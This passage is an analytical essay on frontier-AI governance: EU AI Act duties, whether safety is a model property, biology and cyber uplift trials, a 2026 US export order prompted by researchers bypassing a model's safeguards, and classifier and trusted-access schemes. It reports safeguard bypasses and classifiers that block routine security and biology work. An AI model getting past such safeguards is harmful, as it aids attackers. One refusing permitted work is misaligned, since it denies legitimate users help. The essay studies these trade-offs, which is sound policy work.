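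None of these levels specifies how much harm is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West contrast AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought engineers should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military AI, object that AI companies now do both, often without saying exactly what a system is for.

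A company probably cannot fully answer that last objection for a general-purpose model. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call assessing a model apart from any particular application "upstream" safety. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", for example by assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. A car that passes for a dry motorway may fail for an icy village street. Nobody could assess a chatbot this way in advance for everything people ask it to do.

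### High-risk uses

The EU's list of high-risk uses comes closer to downstream assessment. It includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Once the rules apply, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to manage its risks, check its data, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. These duties will not apply if the firm uses the same model to summarise meetings.

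Each entry on the list is still a label, though a narrower one than a label on the model. The Act lists credit scoring but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. It does not list companionship chatbots, although people have reported mental and physical harm after using chatbots. Whether the list covers a system also depends on the purpose for which its provider offers it, so the list does little about criminals, who will not register the systems they use for phishing. Rules on models can at least apply to the companies whose products criminals use.

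The ratings can disagree about the same system, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Above 10^25 operations? | Dangerous abilities in tests? | High-risk use in the EU? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large model that edits novels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small model that ranks job applicants | No | No | Yes |
| Small specialised model that designs toxins | No | Yes | No |
| Large model that helps to run a power grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |

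The Act's duties for models and for uses do not yet apply equally. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

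Many of the high-risk duties were due to start that month, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Systems built into products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

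For another year, then, a developer has duties because of the computing power behind its model, but the high-risk rules place none on a company that sells a tool for rejecting job applicants. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to both. The Act's bans on certain uses also remain in force. Two more took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

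### Is safety a property of the model?

A threshold for computing power or capability makes sense only if some models are more dangerous than others regardless of how people use them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, challenged that assumption in *AI safety is not a model property* in March 2024. They argued that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, and that the model usually lacks the information needed to judge a request.

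Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to look at a document, as thousands of honest emails do. Because the harm is in the link or attachment, which the model has no access to, the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

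Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation and biology. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. A would-be bioterrorist has to obtain materials, grow cells and avoid infecting himself, and most of his questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work equally well on emails written by people.

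They make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to produce it. They put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same category. At first they also included intimate images made without consent, but they corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture agreed. They added that refusing to make any nude images is still a reasonable trade-off for many developers, because it inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write emails would. Similarly, only one of the EU's two new bans depends on consent.

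Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or setting, and he objected to blanket statements that rule out either. Part of this disagreement is about words. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people usually can't judge safety from the model alone, but also that training models to refuse requests has some use. O'Keefe calls safety a model property wherever changing the model is worthwhile, which it can be even when safety also depends on how and where the model is used.

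The rest of the disagreement depends on how many honest people make the same request as an attacker. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the emails people ask a model to write is for phishing. Refusing them all would turn away 99,999 harmless requests for each harmful one. Now suppose that criminals make half the requests for a program that locks every file on a hospital's network and displays a ransom note, and security testers make the rest. Refusing them all would turn away one harmless request for each harmful one, and a successful attack could kill people.

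An attacker may be able to request that program in pieces that look ordinary, such as a routine that encrypts a file, another that searches through folders, and a page that accepts payments. Each piece has many honest uses, so there is no good reason for a model that assesses one request at a time to refuse any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest in this case. But the attacker has to know which pieces to request and how to fit them together, so refusing to write the whole program still reduces the help that novices get.

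A company can also review a user's requests together. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that investigators who review an account afterwards may have hundreds of queries to examine, and sometimes an actual attack as evidence of intent. The pieces of the ransomware look much more suspicious together than separately. This kind of monitoring needs no change to the model, but it works only while the company runs the model itself.

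AI agents have weakened the argument somewhat since 2024. A person who tells an agent to break into a company and copy its files reveals nearly all of his plans, while a request for one email reveals little. The agent still can't tell whether the company hired him to test its defences. He can say it did, but *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) warns that adversaries can easily fabricate the context a safety system infers from a conversation. Checking the user's identity or employer would provide better evidence.

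Narayanan and Kapoor's biology example is weaker than their phishing example. They write that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a terrorist, but a safeguard can be worthwhile without being certain to work. If refusing a few weapons-specific questions removed half the uplift and affected hardly any honest biologists, a developer should probably do it.

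A low score on a capability test is better evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. If a model cannot write working code even when testers try hard to get the best out of it, it is of little use to an intruder in any setting. But a model that writes excellent code may be harmless or dangerous, depending on who uses it.

A 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University is sympathetic to many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms but tries to structure the dispute instead of settling it. It recommends starting with a harm and working back through everything that contributes to it, including data, models, companies and laws. For each possible intervention, policymakers would then ask who has the expertise, the practical means, the independence and the trust of the people affected.

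The essay applies this method to intimate images made without consent. Dataset suppliers can remove abusive pictures before training, with help from organisations that work with victims. Developers can test whether their models produce such images. Payment companies can cut off sites that sell the images, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law, requires platforms to remove them when a victim reports them. The model is one of several places to intervene, and a good one, because producing the image is itself part of the harm.

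This gives O'Keefe's "sometimes" a practical meaning. It works best for harms that have already happened often enough for people to trace their causes. It helps less with an attack nobody has carried out yet, because policymakers would have to guess at most of the steps. Capability tests are more useful there, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommended them as early warnings of what attackers will soon be able to do.

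Their position has since changed slightly. In May 2026 they argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that governments should mainly strengthen defences, for example by helping schools, hospitals and power companies find their security flaws. They conceded that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, but expected freely available models to catch up within months.

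### How ratings compare with experiments

How much danger a high score indicates depends on how much work remains for the user. In biology, a person still has to do most of the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a virus commonly used in gene therapy. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off.

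Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift, measured as the difference in success rates, was −1.4 percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce. Models that beat experts in written tests had made no clear difference to novices in the lab. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

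The result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With the actual numbers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Its margin of error allows for AI having cut the completion rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

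There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% kept human cells alive and growing through several rounds, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though that estimate too was compatible with no benefit.

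The trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons. The trial does not show that this precaution was a mistake. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder, but they also had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have advanced a great deal since, and the trial did not test how much models help trained biologists.

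In computer security, the model can do nearly all the work itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was well protected, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded in taking it over. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

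The institute thinks this result supports OpenAI's Critical rating, and it is much stronger evidence of ability than a written test. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore does not show how often an ordinary customer could use the models to break into a company whose security staff were watching.

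Those conditions can make the harm many times larger or smaller. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts with a model that always succeeds in the laboratory, and its safeguards stop 900 of them. Of the remaining 100 attacks, 20 succeed if the targets are banks whose security staff stop 80% of them, and 90 succeed if the targets are small hospitals that stop only 10%. The model's capability rating is the same in both cases.

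## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and its safety classifiers passed requests that looked risky in computer security, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 lacked the computer security safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for people who defend networks and maintain critical software.

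A rating of the underlying model would have been the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though the two versions carried different risks. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks in the company's tests, although the testers did not try to evade the safeguards. Fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a classifier, so most people got nearly the full model. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on.

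Three days later the US government put both versions under the same export control, which it withdrew after 18 days.

### The order and its withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS had earlier sent the same kind of letter to Nvidia. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is, roughly, someone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States.

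Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

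The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

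On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and later models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

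| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Organisations on Lutnick's list |
| 1 July | The public, with more requests blocked | A set of American organisations |

Not everyone regained access when the legal control ended, as the last entry shows. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government about its other Glasswing partners, so a foreign partner could still be waiting for a model that no longer needed a licence.

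### The danger and the evidence

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. This was a serious worry because, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, and Anthropic thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. Outside testers had not found one by the launch, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

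The Amazon report was much weaker evidence of danger. Anthropic gave the same work to less capable models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. By that measure, the researchers' results provided almost no uplift, and a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same results from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models and had reviewed the evidence with both Amazon and the government.

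Officials could still have had a good reason to act if the report showed that Fable 5's safeguards were weaker than they had believed. Suppose they had put the chance of a serious bypass at 1%, raised it to 3% after reading the report, and expected such a bypass to do $10 billion of damage. The expected harm would have risen by $200 million, even though the flaws the report described were trivial. But Anthropic says that narrow bypasses exist for every safeguard in the industry. If so, finding another should hardly have changed the officials' estimate.

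Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "was based on our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that researchers there consider both the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

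It is also unclear whether the government judged other models by the same standard. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the dangerous capability was unique to one developer and whether his department had tested every model in the same way. Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But a grudge would not explain why the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which OpenAI did without an export order.

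### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Lutnick also cited a BIS rule that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

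The order applied this rule to foreigners from every country. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. A Norwegian dentist, for example, needed a licence because a Chinese spy might misuse the models. The order left Americans free to use the models, so a spy could try to evade it by posing as an American. That weakens one argument the government could make for covering every country, which is that a spy could easily evade a ban on Chinese users alone by posing as a Norwegian.

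Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export at all. When a person in Oslo types a question, the weights stay on a server and only an answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might have been controlling:

- The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.
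- Certain answers, such as working attack code, might count as "technology" if they contain information necessary for using other controlled items.
- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the law, but it is what the order needed to cover in order to reach every foreign user.

The middle option would have matched the government's concern most closely, because it would have covered attack code but not harmless answers such as recipes. Lutnick's letter instead named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

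The rule on showing controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States applies only to a "release" of that technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a chatbot's answer is such a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, structure or source code. The government might answer that a foreign company could distil the model by training a copy on a huge number of its answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rule excludes that version.

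BIS had long held that remote use is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought it had none. BIS had also never enforced a control on an AI model, including entry 4E091, which covers model weights. Its November rule on rented computing power avoided most of this problem by controlling the supply of chips.

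One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order as beyond the government's powers. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to its product. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the suit began, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. No ruling is publicly known, so the government's theory remains untested.

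### From the model to the user to the request

Lutnick's order named two models but restricted them according to the user's nationality. Once Anthropic found it could not check nationality, the order in effect banned the models themselves. Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic could presumably have readmitted Americans gradually by checking passports, but no company can check the passports of hundreds of millions of people in an evening.

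Nationality would have been a poor guide to risk even if Anthropic could have checked it. An American criminal could have kept his account, while a German programmer repairing a hospital's website would have lost hers. Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, so most of the additional people the order covered lived in friendly countries or in the United States.

Other Anthropic models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. Customers who lost Fable 5 were therefore in much the same position as those whose requests the classifiers had rerouted, but the shutdown affected every session, whereas rerouting had affected fewer than 5% before the order. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost more, because Opus 4.8 could not match its security skills. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

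In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the order also taught foreign governments and companies not to depend on American AI. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised it as free of borders. The order can have affected only the timing and advertising of that release, because a model takes far longer than a day to build. But European politicians also complained of an American "kill switch". Graylin and Rosenwasser exaggerate when they write that such a ban locks out most of the engineers at American AI companies. They rely on the share born abroad, which is as high as 70%, but many of those engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

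The letter of 26 June changed the control to a list of named users. It let the more dangerous version return first, which makes sense only if who has a model matters more than what it can do. A power company's security team with Mythos 5 may well be a smaller risk than an anonymous customer with Fable 5. The change disadvantaged everyone not on the list, including small firms that officials had never heard of and had no particular reason to distrust. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol had the same drawback. About 20 approved organisations received it, and the law firm Steptoe wrote that the list was secret and that nobody could apply to join it.

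By 1 July the control on Fable 5 had shifted to particular types of request. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks what the Amazon researchers did. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Steptoe's columnist, who had already seen Fable 5 refuse routine patent questions because the patents covered medicines, found it "even touchier than before". These errors do much less harm than a shutdown, since Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. But if Anthropic is right that the report showed only routine defensive work, the new classifier makes that work harder for honest programmers and prevents very little harm.

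Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that export controls were built for things that move from one country to another. When a model is on an American server, only access to its capability crosses the border. Reddie doubts that such rules can govern capabilities, and sees policymakers turning to questions of who may use a model, under what conditions and for what purpose.

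The June order supports much of this. A licence requirement for a model can specify which people need permission, but it is poorly suited to separating requests to repair a program from requests to attack one. The order was effective as a threat, since Anthropic improved its classifier and made its promises while the models were off. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the government's voluntary review of new models.

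Reddie's argument is weaker where someone still controls something the capability depends on. Fable 5 could disappear within hours because only Anthropic had the weights, and a government that controls the weights or the chips can still control the capability, if only crudely. Finer control depends on the company that runs the model. Reddie warns that this makes private firms gatekeepers, although they also profit from keeping customers. Anthropic, for example, has to decide how many honest programmers its classifier may block to stop one attacker.

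## Granting AI access by verified user and type of request

Anthropic can make this decision separately for each type of request and each type of user. Suppose an administrator at Mexico's tax authority asks Claude Fable 5 to run Vulmap against her own server, in the same words the intruder used. A safety classifier checks both her request and Fable 5's reply. If it finds anything risky, a weaker Claude model answers instead.

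Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
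| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from errors |

Anthropic categorises requests by how much more they help attackers than defenders. Security teams regularly practise evading antivirus software to test whether their alarms work, but Anthropic prohibits it on Fable 5 because attackers gain far more from it. High-risk requests are part of security professionals' daily work, but Anthropic says it will block them until it has better ways to restrict access to trusted users.

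The administrator's scan and the intruder's are both low-risk dual use. If the administrator then asks for a working exploit to check that a flaw is real, that request is high-risk, while a request for help installing the patch is benign.

Finding a flaw counts as low-risk if other widely available models would find it too, and high-risk otherwise. A request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. The classifier also has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

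### The safety margin

No classifier sorts every request correctly, so Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe. It calls the probably harmless requests blocked this way the safety margin, and made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic explained in its system card that it also chose a wide margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, because that model is better at cyberattacks.

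Suppose a model receives 100,000 security requests, 100 of them harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier reroutes 2,000 harmless requests and misses 20 harmful ones. With a wide margin, it reroutes 10,000 harmless requests and misses five harmful ones. The wide margin stops 15 more harmful requests but reroutes 8,000 more harmless ones, or about 533 for each additional harmful request stopped. It is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request does more than about 533 times as much damage as rerouting a harmless one. A wide margin is easier to justify when the classifier reroutes requests than when it refuses them outright.

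Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives a rough idea of how much rerouting reduces performance for users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic thinks rerouting probably lowered Fable 5.1's scores. The more a programmer's work involves security, the larger the loss would be.

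According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, and useful biology can look much like harmful biology. For example, a request for help developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, would have looked like a request for help with a poison, because scientists developed the drug by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make its victims' blood pressure crash.

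Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it should allow, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. The 7 August update let Fable 5 answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Claude Opus 5.

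### What the published figures measure

Anthropic reports that the August update cut biology fallbacks, its name for these switches to a weaker model, by about 85% in its own testing. It also reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than Fable 5's.

Anthropic has described both the 85% and the 60% reductions in two ways. In August, it described the 85% as a fall in all biology fallbacks, but the Fable 5.1 announcement describes it as a fall in fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The same announcement describes the 60% both as a fall in false positives and as a fall in all cybersecurity interventions per session of Claude Code. The difference could be large. If 300 of 1,000 fallbacks were correct and remained, cutting the other 700 by 85% would leave 405, a fall of about 60%.

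Part of the 60% also comes from a policy change. Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software, though not write exploits for them, so some requests that the classifier was meant to block under the old rules are now allowed. The change may be sensible, but it doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Neither figure measures how many harmful requests get through. In the invented example, a 60% cut would reduce the false positives from 10,000 to 4,000. Anthropic might achieve this with a better classifier that still misses only five harmful requests, or by narrowing the margin and missing 15. Honest users would notice the same improvement either way.

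Some evidence suggests that the safeguards didn't simply get weaker. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, it commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated tests from a third, and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. This suggests that a serious bypass is hard to find, but it doesn't show how often these safeguards miss an ordinary harmful request. OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra in tests of cyber jailbreaks is closer to what an outsider would need to judge that.

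The averages also don't show which users the errors affect. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but most sessions have nothing to do with security or biology. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that in his first tests the system rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic itself lists incident response as benign. If security staff accounted for 2% of sessions and the classifier interrupted every one of them, the average would rise by only two percentage points. Biologists may have had a similar experience in August, since Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research.

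### OpenAI's tiers for security work

A classifier that sees only the request can't distinguish the administrator from the intruder, so both companies also check who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a pilot in which its models would refuse verified defenders less often. Individuals could go through an automated identity check, and OpenAI invited a small number of organisations to use more permissive models.

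Two months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also help analyse compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches customers, without the source code. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme, but at first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI explained that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access.

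OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the access tiers handled two requests. When asked for a program demonstrating a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer checks, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the program. The trusted version refused to try the exploit on a live system, but GPT-5.5-Cyber did so. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not more capable, so all three would have received much the same capability label.

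The second request included no proof that the user was allowed to attack that system. OpenAI relied on verifying the customer and monitoring for misuse. It acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had permission.

The scheme is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak security products and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's identity, security skills and intended work, and it says that buying its products does not guarantee approval. On certain models, Blue reduces refusals for work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. Red covers advanced testing and includes GPT-5.6-Cyber. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval in addition to Red.

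Approved users still have to turn on reduced refusals. A programmer can therefore keep the normal safeguards while building a website, then lift them for a security test.

The tiers make a large difference for some requests. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests tied to advanced security work, compared with 2% for the version for Blue users and 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. These requests included developing chains of exploits, which Blue isn't meant for, so the result is weak evidence of how useful Blue is to someone analysing malware.

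### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing in April 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of these organisations. New partners had to meet security requirements before using the model. By the June announcement, the first group had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

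A power company is a good candidate for access under this approach because an attack on it would do so much damage. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program pays more attention to whether a user is likely to misuse the model. The program has had three tiers since October, and Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes them in detail.

Defense Access is open to organisations and to individuals such as independent researchers. Individuals show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their work. Organisations provide their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

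Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff carry out authorised attacks. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with no such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. The organisation must also run background checks, and at most 75 people may have access.

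Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers and is limited to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, and Glasswing members move to this tier without applying again.

The outcome depends on the request and the user together. These cases show what each level is meant to allow:

| Request | Fable 5.1, unverified | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
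| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install a security patch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether a reported flaw is real | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised break-in test of the company's own website | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised break-in test of a power grid | No | No | No | Yes |
| Attack that knocks a website offline | No | No | No | No |

Classifiers still block some permitted work at every access level. Verification changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a testing firm with Red Team Access gets no extra help if it asks about growing a virus.

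### Trusted access for biologists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for vetted life science professionals and leaves the other safeguards in place. They can use Mythos models for research and drug development that Fable 5.1 would pass to an Opus model. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and announced in late August that it had enrolled the first participants. Researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's page on the latest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

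GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for teams building defences against epidemics and biological attacks. Universities, charities, companies and government-affiliated groups anywhere in the world can apply. The application form, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, covers the team, the project, biosecurity, and how the applicant will control access. One of the first participants was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders by what the sequences do.

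OpenAI chooses projects as well as users for this programme. A respected laboratory that plans to study crop yields would probably not qualify, even if its staff can be trusted, because the programme exists to build defences.

OpenAI has a separate scheme for its general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. An advertising agency that wanted to study viruses, for example, could not meet that last condition. Customers may use the access only for the work in their approved application. They must also report suspected misuse within 24 hours and have someone responsible for watching for insider threats.

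### Giving people results instead of the model

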